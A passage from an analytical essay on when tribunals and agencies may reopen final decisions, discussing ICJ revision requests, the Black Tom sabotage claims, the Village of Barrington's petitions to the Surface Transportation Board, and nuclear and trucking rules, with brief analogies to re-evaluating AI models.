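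Suppose a landlord may evict a tenant either for unpaid rent or for illegal subletting, and a tribunal finds both. A year later the tenant finds the missing rent receipt. The receipt is genuine and nobody was careless in losing it, but the eviction still stands because of the subletting. The Tunisian case was less clear-cut because the judges had weighed many circumstances together and had to decide how much one of them had mattered. When each ground is enough by itself, judges don't need to do this weighing, and the applicant has to overturn every ground.

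The result then depends on whether the second ground was independent. Paolillo (2003), the judge whom El Salvador had appointed, argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Paolillo* that it was not. In his view, the 1992 chamber rejected the claim because El Salvador could not prove the avulsion, and the remark about the history of the dispute was a supplementary point. Otherwise, he reasoned, the chamber would have had no need to examine the evidence about the river. He also noted that the chamber, in its concluding passage, explained the outcome by saying it could not accept El Salvador's account of the old course. And he doubted that silence about an old riverbed during failed negotiations in 1880 could amount to giving up a claim to it.

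I think the majority read the 1992 judgment correctly, though the question is close. The words "any claim" cover a proven jump as well as an unproven one, and courts often examine evidence that turns out not to matter. Paolillo is more convincing on the procedure. By his account, Honduras treated the missing proof as the real ground of the 1992 decision until the last day of the hearings, and raised the conduct argument only when El Salvador could no longer reply. The chamber was still entitled to consider the point, since it held that it must check the conditions of Article 61 whatever the parties say, and that even their consent cannot open a case to revision. But I find it uncomfortable that a request failed on a point the applicant had no chance to answer.

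The 1992 chamber could have prevented the argument by saying whether each of its reasons was enough on its own to support the judgment. Because it did not, another panel had to work this out eleven years later, when the answer would determine whether the case was reopened.

### A second copy of the chart

El Salvador's other discovery was in the Newberry Library in Chicago, where it found copies of the chart and report from the brigantine *El Activo*'s 1794 expedition to survey the Gulf of Fonseca. The chart shows the mouth of the Goascorán where it is now. The 1992 chamber had relied on copies of both documents from the Naval Museum in Madrid. El Salvador argued that the differences between the versions cast doubt on all of them.

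The judges compared the copies and found that the charts differed in the placement of titles, the legends and the handwriting, and the reports in spelling, accents and the opening and closing formulas. But every version put the mouth of the river in the same place. The new copies therefore supported the 1992 finding, so the judges did not need to decide whether El Salvador should have found them earlier. Honduras said they had been in the library's catalogue since at least 1927.

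Paolillo replied that small discrepancies add up, and that the chamber in 1992 may have relied on a document of no evidential value. His argument is weaker because the copies did not disagree about the river.

El Salvador also asked the judges to reconsider other facts, including a volcanic eruption and the negotiations of the 1880s, which it admitted were not new but thought useful as context. The judges refused because an applicant cannot use one new fact to reopen the rest of the case.

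### Whether new evidence is a new fact

Honduras also objected, more basically, that Article 61 covers the discovery of facts, and that a study or a document is only evidence of a fact. It cited a 1924 opinion of the ICJ's predecessor about a monastery on the Albanian border, according to which "fresh documents do not in themselves amount to fresh facts". El Salvador relied on a 1922 decision of a Franco-German tribunal and on the drafting history. The chamber did not decide the question.

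That history favours El Salvador. Paolillo recounts that Italy proposed adding the word "document" to the article but withdrew the proposal after another delegate explained that discovering a fact already included discovering a document. Geiß reads the drafting the same way. Paolillo also claimed that the chamber implicitly accepted documents as facts when it went straight to decisiveness. This overstates what the chamber did, since the judges said they were only "supposing" the facts to be new.

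El Salvador had argued in the original case that the river had suddenly changed course, but in 1992 this was still unproved. If only the underlying fact counts, a state that suspected the truth but could not prove it cannot seek revision, while a state that never thought of it can. That result is hard to justify. But if every new piece of evidence counts as a fact, a losing party can always commission another study and apply again.

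The 2002 studies show this difficulty most clearly, because El Salvador produced the evidence itself, ten years after the judgment, about something that happened long before it. Retesting an AI model after a finding likewise produces new evidence about an earlier fact. The 2003 judgments neither exclude such evidence nor clearly admit it. The Ferrandi reports give little support for admitting it, because the request that relied on them failed.

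### Malaysia: counting the days

In a judgment of 23 May 2008, the ICJ awarded Singapore the island of Pedra Branca, at the eastern end of the Singapore Strait. Malaysia read the judgment as resting on a shared understanding that the island had passed to Singapore from Johor, now a Malaysian state. On 2 February 2017 it filed its *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 23 May 2008*. Malaysia had found three sets of papers in the British National Archives, which it said showed that Singapore's own officials had not thought the island was theirs.

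The first set was an exchange of telegrams from 1958, in which Singapore's governor discussed how wider territorial waters would affect shipping and suggested an international corridor through the strait. Malaysia argued that he would not have needed a corridor so close to Pedra Branca if Singapore had owned the island. Malaysia also relied on papers about an Indonesian gunboat that harassed a ship near the lighthouse that year, and on a naval sketch map from the 1960s that left the island out. Singapore (2018) replied that the governor had used the lighthouse only as a landmark, that "near" the lighthouse could mean several countries' waters, and that the map showed curfew areas south of Singapore's main island, where there was no reason to draw Pedra Branca.

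Malaysia applied nearly sixteen months before the ten-year limit expired on 23 May 2018. The six-month limit, which runs from discovery, was much closer. Malaysia said its researchers had found the telegrams and the gunboat papers on 4 August 2016, so it had until 4 February 2017 and applied two days before that deadline. It dated the discovery of the map to 8 November 2016, which would have given it until 8 May 2017.

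Singapore disputed the August date. On 29 March 2015 a historian named Shaharil, a former adviser to the Malaysian government's lawyers, had published a blog post that quoted the governor's telegram and described the gunboat incident. If the time limit ran from that date, it expired in September 2015 and the application was sixteen months late. Singapore also found it suspicious that the Malaysian researchers had ordered the right file at 11.05 on their first morning, even though the catalogue described it as concerning Indonesia.

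Malaysia answered that Shaharil had written the post as a private person, so one issue was whose knowledge counts as a state's. The same issue had come up in Yugoslavia's case. Bosnia pointed out that Koštunica was already calling for UN membership in September 2000, more than six months before Yugoslavia applied for revision, and Yugoslavia replied that he was then only a candidate. Geiß thinks that only the knowledge of state officials and bodies should count. On that view, the six-month limit does not start until an official reads the blog post. Singapore claimed, however, that the Malaysian authorities had blocked access to Shaharil's post, which would mean that they knew of it.

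The map was more likely to meet the time limit for applying, but it was harder for Malaysia to show that it had searched diligently enough before the judgment. An adviser at the archives had told Malaysia's researcher in January 2017 that the file had probably been open since December 1998, almost ten years before the judgment. Malaysia's application, filed two weeks later, said that the British government had released all the papers after the judgment. If Singapore was right that Malaysia had found the telegrams too long before it applied and should have found the map before the court ruled, none of the three sets of papers met all the conditions.

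Malaysia also had trouble saying what its new fact was. At first it pointed both to the documents and to what Singapore's officials had believed. Later it said the fact was that the two sides had never agreed to transfer the island. Singapore replied by quoting Malaysia's pleadings in the original case, where Malaysia had argued that Singapore showed no sign before 1980 of thinking it owned the island. A party that names the underlying fact as its new fact may already have argued it unsuccessfully in the original case.

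The judges never ruled on any of this. According to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 23 May 2008* (2018), Malaysia wrote on 28 May 2018 that the two states had agreed to end the case, and the court removed it from its list the next day. The outer time limit for revision had expired five days before the letter, so Malaysia could not apply again about this judgment, even if it found new documents in the archives.

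### Four requests, none admitted

Between 1984 and 2018 four states asked the ICJ to revise a judgment. The court rejected three of the requests, and the fourth ended by agreement.

This record arguably shows that the rule works. Geiß regards revision as a narrow exception to finality, and most of what the applicants presented was weak. Tunisia's coordinates undermined its own complaint, Yugoslavia relied on a later event, and the Chicago chart confirmed the finding it was meant to overturn. All three applications would probably have failed even under a much more generous rule. The rule has not encouraged frivolous requests either. Honduras warned that admitting one request would invite every disappointed state to try, but Paolillo thought the small number of requests in sixty years showed that this fear was unfounded.

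Others will conclude that revision is unavailable in practice. Paolillo, who would have admitted El Salvador's request, regretted that the chamber had missed the chance to admit a revision request for the first time. Geiß thought that at the first stage the applicant should have to show only a plausible possibility of a different result, since nobody can prove beyond doubt how judges would have decided. He pointed to the rule of the European Court of Human Rights, which refers to a fact that "might" have a decisive influence. If the judges decide at the first stage that the evidence would not have changed the outcome, they have little left to decide at the second.

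The conditions are also in tension, because the more a document matters to a dispute, the easier it is for the other side to say that the applicant should have looked for it. Malaysia tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the 2008 judgment rested on a point neither state had pleaded, so nobody could have been expected to research it. Singapore called it illogical to argue this while also claiming to have searched diligently. I don't think it is, because a party can search carefully for evidence on the points it expects to matter and still miss evidence on a point it doesn't expect.

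I lean towards thinking the exception is merely rare, but four requests are too few to settle it, and we can't tell from them how many states had good evidence and decided that applying was hopeless. Of the evidence in the four requests, only El Salvador's river studies might have passed a milder first-stage test. The telegrams suggest another difficulty. They dated from 1958 and, according to the blog post, the archives opened the file in 2013. A state whose proof lies in another government's closed files can use Article 61 only if that government happens to open them within ten years of the judgment.

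## The Black Tom sabotage claims: an international commission that reopened its decision

The ICJ has refused every request for revision that it has decided, but none of those applicants claimed to have lost because the other side lied. The United States made that complaint before the Mixed Claims Commission, which it and Germany had set up in 1922 to settle American claims from the First World War. The commission had no written rule on reopening its decisions, but in June 1939 it annulled a unanimous decision from October 1930.

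### Two fires and an unproven case

Shortly after midnight on 30 July 1916, fire broke out at Black Tom, a pier in New York Harbor where the Lehigh Valley Railroad transferred munitions bound for the Allies. The explosions that followed killed at least four people and caused about $20 million in damage. On 11 January 1917, while the United States was still neutral, a fire destroyed a munitions plant at Kingsland, New Jersey.

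The first investigators at Black Tom did not blame saboteurs, and at first neither did the railroad. *The Black Tom Explosion* (Pika, Konrad and Ingenlath, 2025) recounts that the railroad had paid detectives to follow a suspected arsonist, Michael Kristoff, but kept their reports to itself. When it was sued over the explosion, it told the courts that the munitions had caught fire spontaneously. In 1924 it instead blamed German agents and asked the commission to make Germany pay.

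The commission had an American member, a German member and an umpire, who decided any question the other two disagreed on. Both governments had promised to accept its decisions as "final and binding". The commission heard the case in Washington in April 1929 and again at The Hague in September 1930, after the umpire died.

On 16 October 1930 the commission dismissed the claims. According to *The Sabotage Claims Against Germany* (1940), it found that Germany had authorised sabotage in the neutral United States and had sent men to carry it out, but it could not connect those men to the fires. Kristoff said that a stranger called Grantnor had hired him to carry suitcases of blueprints from city to city. His story would implicate Germany if Grantnor was really the German agent Hinsch, but the Americans could not prove that he was. The commission thought that Kristoff might have set the fire but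 that the evidence fell "far short" of making Germany responsible. It called two former German agents, Paul Hilken and Fred Herrmann, "liars, not presumptive but proven". It also said it believed the German government then in office had been ready to bring out the truth.

### A message in lemon juice

The American agent, the lawyer who presented the claims, asked for a rehearing in January 1931. He objected that the umpire had deliberated with the two commissioners and signed their decision, when the umpire's job was only to settle their disagreements. On 30 March 1931 the commission unanimously refused, because the umpire had always taken part in important cases.

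By then the Americans had stronger evidence. Hilken said that on Christmas Day 1930 he had found the January 1917 issue of *Blue Book*, a popular magazine, in the attic of his old house in Baltimore. Herrmann had sent it to him from Mexico in 1917 with a secret message inside. *The Explosion and the Testimony* (Nelson, 2012) says the message was written in a mixture of lemon juice and coded pinpricks, and that Hilken had made it visible at the time by rubbing the page with a hot iron. The message asked for $25,000 and mentioned Hinsch, Kingsland and the "Jersey City Terminal", meaning Black Tom. It also listed Kristoff among the people who might give them away if cornered.

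The American agent filed a second request on 1 July 1931, with the magazine as his main exhibit. The commissioners disagreed, so the decision fell to a new umpire, US Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts. He wrote that if the message was genuine, he could ignore all the other new evidence and still hold Germany responsible. Both commissioners accepted this, according to *Litigation of the Sabotage Claims Against Germany* (1941). The dispute was therefore only about whether the message was real, whereas the judges in Tunisia's case had spent much of their effort on whether the coordinates mattered.

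Roberts was not convinced. The magazine came from a man the commission had already called a liar, who had not at first handed over the other letters he said he had found with it. The message also touched on nearly every disputed point in the American case, and Roberts found it absurd that a spy would send such unnecessary detail into an enemy country, to a colleague under surveillance. He dismissed the request on 3 December 1932. He did not decide whether the commission had any power to reopen, because the evidence would not have changed the result.

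### Error, new evidence and fraud

The third request, on 4 May 1933, was the first to allege that witnesses for Germany had obtained the 1930 and 1932 decisions by fraud and collusion.

Germany refused to argue the point. In a note to the State Department, its chargé d'affaires, Leitner, relied on the words "final and binding" and on the commission's own 1930 decision in a bank's case, which he read as holding that new evidence gives neither side a right to a rehearing. He predicted that the sabotage claimants would never accept a defeat, and complained that other losing claimants had started to file requests too. In his view the commission could not rule on the question, because the governments had promised to treat its decisions as final and only they could release each other from that promise.

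Roberts rejected that last argument on 15 December 1933. He reasoned that a commission has to interpret the agreement that created it, and so can decide how far its own powers go. There was a precedent under the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States, when the British Lord Chancellor called a similar doubt absurd.

The Mixed Claims Commission's *Lehigh Valley Railroad Company & Others v. Germany* (1933) distinguishes three possible grounds for reopening a case. The commission could correct its own mistakes, such as a miscalculation, a misreading of the evidence or a serious error of law. It could not reopen a case merely because a party had found new evidence, but it could if fraud had misled it. Roberts held that every tribunal has an "inherent power to reopen and to revise a decision induced by fraud", even if no treaty clause grants it. He argued that if a tribunal may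 correct mistakes it made by itself, it must also be able to correct mistakes a party tricked it into making.

This is almost the reverse of the ICJ's rule. Article 61 allows revision for a newly discovered fact but not for poor reasoning, while the commission could correct its reasoning but not consider newly discovered evidence. Taken literally, the ruling would have left an honest claimant with no remedy even if it found a genuine and conclusive document the day after losing. The commission could return to the magazine only because the Americans also alleged that German witnesses had lied, including about the magazine.

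The commission could use this power only while it was still sitting. Leitner pointed out that it had practically finished its work more than two years earlier, and that only the sabotage claimants' requests had kept it open. The claimants had therefore helped preserve the power they were now invoking. The limit had mattered in an older case against Mexico, the Weil claim, where the request for a rehearing reached the umpire only after the commissioners had stopped work.

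### From the 1933 ruling to the awards

The ruling only allowed the Americans to try to prove fraud, which took another five and a half years. On 3 June 1936 the commission set aside the 1932 refusal, with the German commissioner's agreement, but the original decision of October 1930 was still in force. A month later negotiators in Munich agreed a settlement at Hermann Göring's request, but the German Foreign Office, which had been left out, helped to block it.

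Some of the new evidence came from places the claimants did not control. *The Arbitration of the Sabotage Claims Against Germany* (1939) mentions a German report of April 1917 that turned up in Austrian government archives in 1935. The report listed Kingsland among 21 munitions factories that had recently blown up, with a promise of "further surprises". The Americans also produced a letter from one of Germany's main witnesses to another German agent. The witness had repeatedly denied knowing anything about sabotage, but the letter showed that he knew all about it.

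After the last arguments in January 1939, Roberts and the American commissioner, Christopher Garnett, both concluded that fraud had produced the 1930 decision. The German commissioner, Victor Huecking, answered that even if German witnesses had lied, the lies made no difference unless the Americans could prove their own case. This is another form of the decisiveness test, and a reasonable one, since a claimant with no proof should not win merely because its opponent was dishonest. Roberts and Garnett thought they could reopen the decision without going that far, but agreed to examine the American case. They were still examining it when Huecking resigned on 1 March 1939.

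Roberts and Garnett carried on without him. On 15 June 1939 they found that Germany had knowingly made false statements in its pleadings when it denied authorising sabotage in the neutral United States. They also found that Hinsch had lied to discredit the magazine, and that the commission had relied on his lies in 1932. They annulled the 1930 decision, accepted the message as genuine and held Germany liable for both fires.

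On 30 October 1939 the commission made 153 awards. The New York Times (1939) reported a total of $21,157,227 before interest and $49,991,242 with interest to the start of that month. The railroad's share was about $9.9 million before interest.

### Why fraud is a separate ground

A party that won by deceiving the tribunal has a weak claim to the protection of finality, because it knew the decision was unsafe and could have avoided the second hearing by telling the truth at the first. Roberts was also concerned about the tribunal's own standing, and wrote that no tribunal worthy of the name could leave such a decision in place if the allegations were true.

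Fraud also changes how one should judge a late discovery, because an applicant usually has a good answer to the diligence test if the other side hid the evidence. In 1929 the umpire told Germany that he trusted it to produce its records on an important sabotage cable, and the 1930 decision praised Germany's good faith. The Americans could hardly have been expected to show that this trust was misplaced before they had the evidence. Tunisia's excuse was much weaker, since Libya's description of its concession was vague but not false.

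The railroad was a less sympathetic applicant. It had suspected Kristoff since 1916, withheld the detectives' reports and argued for years that nobody had set the fire. Under a strict diligence test, it might have struggled to explain why it had not blamed Germany before 1924. But the claims formally belonged to the United States, and the ruling on fraud depended on what Germany's witnesses had done.

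Older American cases had treated fraud as special, even when the winner was American. In *Frelinghuysen v. Key* (1884), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to hold back money that a commission had awarded to American claimants against Mexico while it negotiated a retrial. The court said that technical rules of pleading should not get in the way when someone alleges that an international award was obtained by fraud. That remedy depended on the winning government's willingness to give up its own citizens' award, whereas Roberts's ruling gave the tribunal itself the power to act.

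A fraud exception can defeat the rule against new evidence. In most disputes one side denies what the other alleges, so any late document that proves the allegation also shows that the denial was false. A losing party could then present every such discovery as proof of fraud. The 1939 decision avoids this problem because Germany had known that its statements were false and the commission had relied on false evidence. An honest denial that turns out to be wrong would meet neither condition.

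### Objections to the reversal

Leitner's complaint about endless litigation was partly fair. The claims went through three requests for rehearing and took almost nine years from the first decision to the last. But the other losing claimants did not get the same chance. In May 1934 the two governments agreed that the commission would take no new cases and reopen no decided ones, apart from the sabotage claims and one other. Germany also caused some of the delay. It asked for a postponement that delayed the case by a year, and in November 1937 its agent refused an American offer to stop gathering evidence and go straight to a decision.

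The reversal also hurt Americans who had nothing to do with the fraud. Those who had won earlier awards were still waiting for full payment from a US Treasury fund that held only about $24 million. Two companies among them sued to stop the sabotage awards and lost. In *Z. & F. Assets Realization Corporation v. Hull* (1940), the D.C. Circuit treated the validity of the awards as a political question that judges could not answer. The US Supreme Court, with Roberts taking no part, upheld the result in 1941 on the narrower ground that the Secretary of State had certified the awards and the law made his certificate conclusive. So neither court decided whether the commission had been entitled to reopen the case.

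Huecking's resignation raises a more serious doubt. He accused Roberts of bias and said that the deliberations were still at a preliminary stage. Germany, which never named a successor, objected that the umpire could act only when two commissioners disagreed, and only one remained. It did not argue that the commission had ceased to exist. Roberts replied that the two commissioners had already disagreed in his presence. Germany was badly placed to complain, because it had defended the umpire's presence at deliberations in 1931, when the Americans objected to it. And if a member could stop a tribunal by resigning after the arguments had closed, any government that expected to lose would have a reason to withdraw its member.

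The charge of bias is harder to sustain because Roberts ruled for Germany on the same magazine in 1932, and a German commissioner joined him in withdrawing that ruling in 1936. It is still uncomfortable that an American umpire and an American commissioner made the final decision against Germany by themselves, after it had stopped taking part.

The evidence came largely from people with something to gain. In 1930 the commission noticed that the railroad's detective reports looked selective. The magazine came from Hilken, who had changed sides in 1928. Stein, a document examiner who had been a witness for the claimants, later accused them of suppressing his unfavourable report on the age of the message. The American side said it had never heard of the report. The German commissioner had privately told the umpire about it months before the Americans learned of it. Germany was paying its own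 examiner, Osborn, who reached a similar view. In 1932 the German agent put his fee at $5,000, but in 1936 the agent said Osborn had been paid $6,500 and would receive another $6,000.

The Austrian report and the witness's letter answer part of this objection, because they did not depend on Hilken. They are strong evidence that German witnesses had lied about sabotage, which supports the decision to reopen. They are weaker evidence that the magazine was genuine, since a person can lie to discredit a forgery as well as a real document. The awards rested on the magazine, so the case for reopening was stronger than the case for the final result.

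## Village of Barrington: petitions to reopen a US agency decision

Unlike the Mixed Claims Commission, which had to settle the question of reopening in the middle of a case, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railways, has a written rule. *Petitions to reopen administratively final actions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets anyone ask the Board "at any time" to reopen a final decision. The petitioner must show a material error, new evidence or substantially changed circumstances. The rule sets no deadline, whether counted from the decision or from the discovery of new evidence, and no waiting period or limit on the number of attempts.

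The Village of Barrington, a suburb of Chicago, made three such requests between 2011 and 2017. It wanted a railway company to pay for an underpass where trains held up traffic on a busy road. The Board refused each time. The village challenged the first and third refusals in court and lost both cases.

### Forty hours of waiting cars

In 2007 the railway Canadian National agreed to pay $300 million for a line that runs in a 120-mile arc around Chicago. The railway's freight trains could take 24 hours to travel 30 miles through the city, and the purchase would let them go around it. The trains would instead run through the suburbs along the arc, where drivers would have to wait for them because nearly three-quarters of the road crossings had no bridge or underpass.

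Before the Board approved the purchase, its staff forecast 2015 conditions at 112 crossings. According to Judge Tatel (2011) in *Village of Barrington, Illinois v. Surface Transportation Board*, a crossing counted as "substantially affected" if traffic there would move very badly, if a queue would block another major road, or if trains would delay vehicles for a total of more than 2,400 minutes (40 hours) a day. Thirteen crossings met at least one of these criteria. The Board ordered a bridge or underpass at two of them and made Canadian National pay 67% of the cost of one and 78.5% of the other. Four got signals telling drivers to keep a junction clear. The Board left two to an agreement between the railway and the city of Joliet and ordered nothing at the other five.

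A village that proves its crossing is over 40 hours has therefore shown only that the Board should consider it for help. In the invented virus test, by contrast, a score of 80 stops the developer's work automatically, so a corrected score of 76 settles the matter.

The Board's staff forecast 31.78 hours of delay a day at the US Highway 14 crossing in Barrington, compared with 2.49 hours without the new trains. The village's consultant simulated individual drivers' movements and estimated at least 135 hours. The Board then ran its own simulation, in which the purchase added 4% to 5% to rush-hour delay around Barrington and most of the congestion came from too many cars at nearby junctions. The staff concluded that an underpass would hardly help, because traffic lights and a separate commuter railway would still hold cars up. The Board approved the purchase in December 2008 without an underpass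 for Barrington.

The village appealed, but its lawyers first mentioned the consultant's study in their reply brief, when the Board could no longer respond. The court declined to consider the study and rejected the appeal in March 2011. No judge had weighed the village's best evidence against the 2008 forecast, and the time for an appeal had passed.

### A lower estimate

In October 2011 the village asked the Board to reopen the decision and make Canadian National pay at least 84% of the cost of an underpass. Its main evidence was an updated study based on train traffic observed that summer. The study estimated the added delay in 2015 at 98 to 100 hours a day. In a letter from the Office of Senator Durbin (2011), two senators supported the request and pointed to "potentially flawed data" behind the original decision.

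The Board argued that the study was not really new because most of its inputs were the same as in 2008. In *Village of Barrington, Illinois v. Surface Transportation Board*, Judge Garland (2014) disagreed, because nobody could have shown the Board in 2008 how trains would run in 2011.

The ICJ would have treated those trains as a later event and rejected the evidence. But the Board's finding was a forecast, and only later events can show whether a forecast was right, so a rule that excluded them would make forecasts almost impossible to correct. Because the Board's rule admits both new evidence and changed circumstances, it mattered little which of the two the village's observations were.

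The village still lost. The Board reasoned that if an estimate of 135 hours or more had not justified an underpass in 2008, an estimate of 98 to 100 could not justify one now. Garland and the other judges found no abuse of discretion in that reasoning.

One weakness in this reasoning is that the 2011 estimate, though lower, may be the stronger evidence, because it used observations while the 2008 estimate relied on predictions of how the railway would run its trains. Both estimates were also far above 40 hours and above the Board's own figure of 31.78. The Board answered that 40 hours had never guaranteed a bridge or underpass, and that only two of the thirteen eligible crossings had received one.

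The Board's better reason was that most of the added delay would occur even without the new trains. The village's own study predicted that delay at the crossing would grow by 260 hours a day between 2007 and 2015 without them. On those figures, the railway would cause about 100 of the 360 extra hours, or 28%. The Board's practice was to make a railway pay for the effects of its purchase, not for congestion that would exist anyway. As in El Salvador's case before the ICJ, a second ground supported the result, and the new evidence did not affect that ground.

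### Why courts review new evidence but not old errors

The village also argued that the 2008 decision used faulty methods. Garland and his colleagues would not consider this argument because of ICC v. Locomotive Engineers, the 1987 case about train crews. That case also binds the Board, which succeeded the Interstate Commerce Commission. When a request relies on new evidence or changed circumstances, the US Supreme Court lets judges overturn a refusal to reopen only for "the clearest abuse of discretion".

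The majority wanted to protect the sixty-day limit on appeals, and it also thought courts would have no sensible way to judge a late complaint of error. If courts intervened only for glaring mistakes, they would have to decide how bad a mistake must be, even though they already defer heavily to agencies on ordinary ones. A party that acts promptly is no worse off under the ruling, because a timely request for reconsideration stops the sixty days from running until the agency answers.

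Justice Stevens, writing for the other four justices, objected that the statute lists the three grounds together without distinguishing between them. He would have looked at the agency's reason for refusing. If it refused because of how it read a statute, judges could decide whether that reading was correct. The majority replied that agencies usually refuse without giving reasons, so this method would seldom work.

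Stevens has the stronger textual argument, but the majority's position is easier to defend as policy. That position is less fair to a party that could not have recognised the error in time, for example because finding it required an expert.

The ruling also gives agencies an odd incentive to refuse to reopen a case rather than reopen it and confirm the decision. A court can review a confirmation in full, but it cannot review an agency's answers to claims of error if the agency formally refuses to reopen, even after discussing every argument at length. The Board refused in this way in 2012.

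This mattered most in 2017, when the village argued that the Board had been wrong all along to blame existing traffic. It cited the Board's forecast of 2.49 hours of delay without the new trains and 31.78 with them, which meant the new trains would cause more than 90% of the waiting at the crossing. The Board was considering congestion on the road as a whole, most of which came from the junctions. Judges hearing a timely appeal could have asked which measure should decide who pays. But the figures had been in the file since 2008, so by 2018 the court had no power to consider the argument.

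An agency can still correct an old error if it chooses. A board that heard federal contract disputes did so in *Twigg Corporation v. General Services Administration* (Daniels, 1999). The board had awarded a builder the cost of a rise in electricians' wages after finding that a subcontractor's price didn't allow for the rise. The only evidence was a statement in an affidavit that the subcontractor had used the old wage rate "to assist in formulating" its price. The government had not objected to the statement in time and had no evidence that the finding was wrong. Ten weeks after the decision, the board reread the statement, decided that it didn't support the finding, and reopened the record. If the board had refused to reopen the record, a court following Locomotive Engineers could not have forced it to.

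### Two more petitions

In November 2014 the village asked the Board to make Canadian National pay 79% of the cost, or $47 million. It said that a boom in oil shipments had brought more trains, longer trains and more dangerous cargo than anyone had foreseen. The Board refused, saying that 17.5 trains a day had passed through in 2014, fewer than the 20.3 it had forecast for 2015. The village had put the average train at 8,568 feet, but it had counted only trains that blocked a crossing for more than ten minutes. The average for all trains was 6,916 feet, close to the forecast of 6,829. The village did not challenge the refusal in court.

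The village tried again in January 2017, together with the state transport department, and asked for 58%, or $37.5 million. In *Village of Barrington, Illinois v. Surface Transportation Board*, Judge Flaum (2018) reviewed the evidence item by item for a different appeals court, the Seventh Circuit. He applied a diligence test, so evidence that the village had merely raised late did not count as new. The road's status as a strategic route failed this test because it dated from 1993, and a federal planning grant from 2010 also failed.

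Flaum accepted three items as new: container traffic from a Canadian port had grown, the railway had asked for bids to lay a second track, and trains had become longer and slower. He held that none required a different result. A railway executive had stated that the port would add only half a train a day, and that the company had dropped its plan for a second track because it would not earn enough.

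The village lost one piece of evidence by holding it back for three months. After the Board refused the January request, the village asked for reconsideration and offered a new estimate of 118 hours of delay a day in spring 2016. Its experts had calculated the figure in February, while the request was still pending, from data that the village could have used in January. The figure described traffic more than seven years after the original decision, but the Board and the court both ruled that it was not new because they compared it with the latest record, not the first one. An applicant that may petition at any time must therefore include all its available evidence in each petition.

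The Board should have given more attention to the evidence that trains were longer and slower than it had forecast. Its forecast assumed trains of 6,829 feet at 40 miles an hour, which take just under two minutes to pass. The village's figures for three months of 2016 were 7,800 feet and 28 miles an hour, or three minutes and ten seconds per train. The Board replied that longer trains can reduce waiting, because the gates stay down for a fixed time before and after each one. That may be true if the same freight travels in fewer trains, but it does not address the lower speed.

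When cars arrive at a steady rate, a longer closure stops more of them and makes each one wait longer, so total delay grows roughly with the square of the closure's length. With half a minute added per train for the gates and the 18.1 trains a day that ran in 2016, the village's figures imply about twice the delay the Board had forecast, which would put the crossing well over 40 hours. This estimate is rough and relies on three months of disputed data. The Board's usual position was also that 40 hours of delay did not entitle anyone to an underpass.

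Much of the evidence the Board relied on in 2017 came from Canadian National, including train counts and statements by its executives. The village had some reason to distrust this evidence, because the Board had fined the railway $250,000 in 2010 for knowingly underreporting how often its trains blocked crossings. Flaum acknowledged that the village might be sceptical, but held that the Board decides how much weight evidence deserves.

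The Board also said in 2017 that growth in traffic was by then just as likely to come from the economy, energy prices or changes in the industry as from a purchase it had approved eight years earlier. The same reasoning would weaken the evidence in any late request, even where no deadline bars it.

### Finality and the underpass

The purchase itself was never at risk. Canadian National completed it in January 2009 and ran its trains throughout the dispute. But it had bought the line on known terms, and $47 million would have added nearly a sixth to the price. The company had a real reliance interest, although the Board had warned it that the terms might change by imposing an oversight period during which it could order further measures. The Board extended this period to January 2017 at the request of Barrington and a coalition of communities (Surface Transportation Board, 2014). The village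 filed its third petition thirteen days before the period ended.

The power to reopen can also help keep a dispute out of court. In 2011, local governments objected that if work on the two crossings the Board had ordered did not start by 2015, Canadian National would no longer have to pay for them. The court called the objection premature, because the Board could reopen the case and extend the deadline if the delay was not the state's fault.

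The village is getting its underpass anyway, mostly through means other than its petitions. In *Barrington Receives $48 Million in Underpass Funding*, the village announced a federal grant to be combined with state, local and Canadian National contributions. *From the Chicago suburbs to short line railroad companies, proposed merger heightens concerns* (Lippert, 2026) reports that construction was under way in 2026, nineteen years after village president Karen Darch began campaigning for the underpass.

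The head of the regional planning agency said at the groundbreaking that the underpass would make "a meaningful difference" to residents, according to the Daily Herald, a local newspaper. The Board's staff had predicted a "minimal benefit to traffic flow". Both can be true, because an underpass also helps ambulances reach the hospital. The public funding suggests that the Board took a narrow view of what an underpass was for, though it doesn't show that the railway should have paid for the project.

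### A waiting period and an exception for grave issues

Other US agencies control late requests more tightly. In trucking safety cases, *Motions for rehearing or for modification* (2005), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets any party ask to change an order once it has been in effect for a year. The party must describe the changed circumstances and attach its evidence. The EU AI Act also has a waiting period.

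Suppose an inspector confuses two trucking companies with similar names, and an order against the wrong one takes effect in January. The company finds the mix-up in March. It cannot use this section until the following January, and even then it would be pointing to an old mistake, not a changed circumstance. A waiting period makes sense when the subject of an order is likely to improve with time, such as a company with poor brakes, but a false finding does harm immediately, and waiting adds nothing to the evidence.

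A one-year waiting period would not have spared the Board much work either. The village made its first request almost three years after the decision, and its second and third requests would have been late enough to be allowed even if each refusal had started a new year. Only the requests for reconsideration, which came within weeks of a refusal, would have fallen inside the period.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, puts more weight on the quality of a request than on its timing. Its rule covers hearings in which the record of evidence has closed, so it can apply before a final decision. Under *Motions to reopen* (2004), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the evidence must concern a significant safety or environmental issue and must make a materially different result likely. Whoever files the request must support each point with sworn statements from experts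 or people who know the facts. The request must also be timely, but the presiding officer may consider "an exceptionally grave issue" raised late.

This decisiveness test is stricter than the Board's in one respect. The nuclear rule forbids reopening unless the applicant meets the test, whereas the Board may reopen on weaker evidence if it chooses, though courts will not force it to. The gravity of an issue excuses only lateness, so a serious allegation without good evidence still fails.

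The exception also favours evidence that a danger was missed over evidence that one was overstated. An engineer who finds a serious crack in a reactor that the commission believed sound can file late, but an operator who finds that a reported crack was a smudge on the film must file on time, because a false alarm is hardly an exceptionally grave issue. Applied to AI models, the same wording would allow late evidence that a model is dangerous, but probably not late evidence that a developer had halted a harmless one.

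## The EPA's greenhouse gas endangerment finding

The Village of Barrington could petition the Surface Transportation Board at any time, but the Clean Air Act gives people who object to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule a much more limited opportunity to challenge it. In 2010 the agency denied ten petitions against its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and in 2022 it denied four more. In February 2026 it withdrew the finding without deciding that the petitioners had been right about the science or applying the test they had failed.

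### A finding that triggers a duty

Section 202(a) of the act requires the EPA Administrator to set emission standards for new vehicles if the Administrator judges that their emissions add to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare. This judgment is a threshold finding because the Administrator must set standards after making it.

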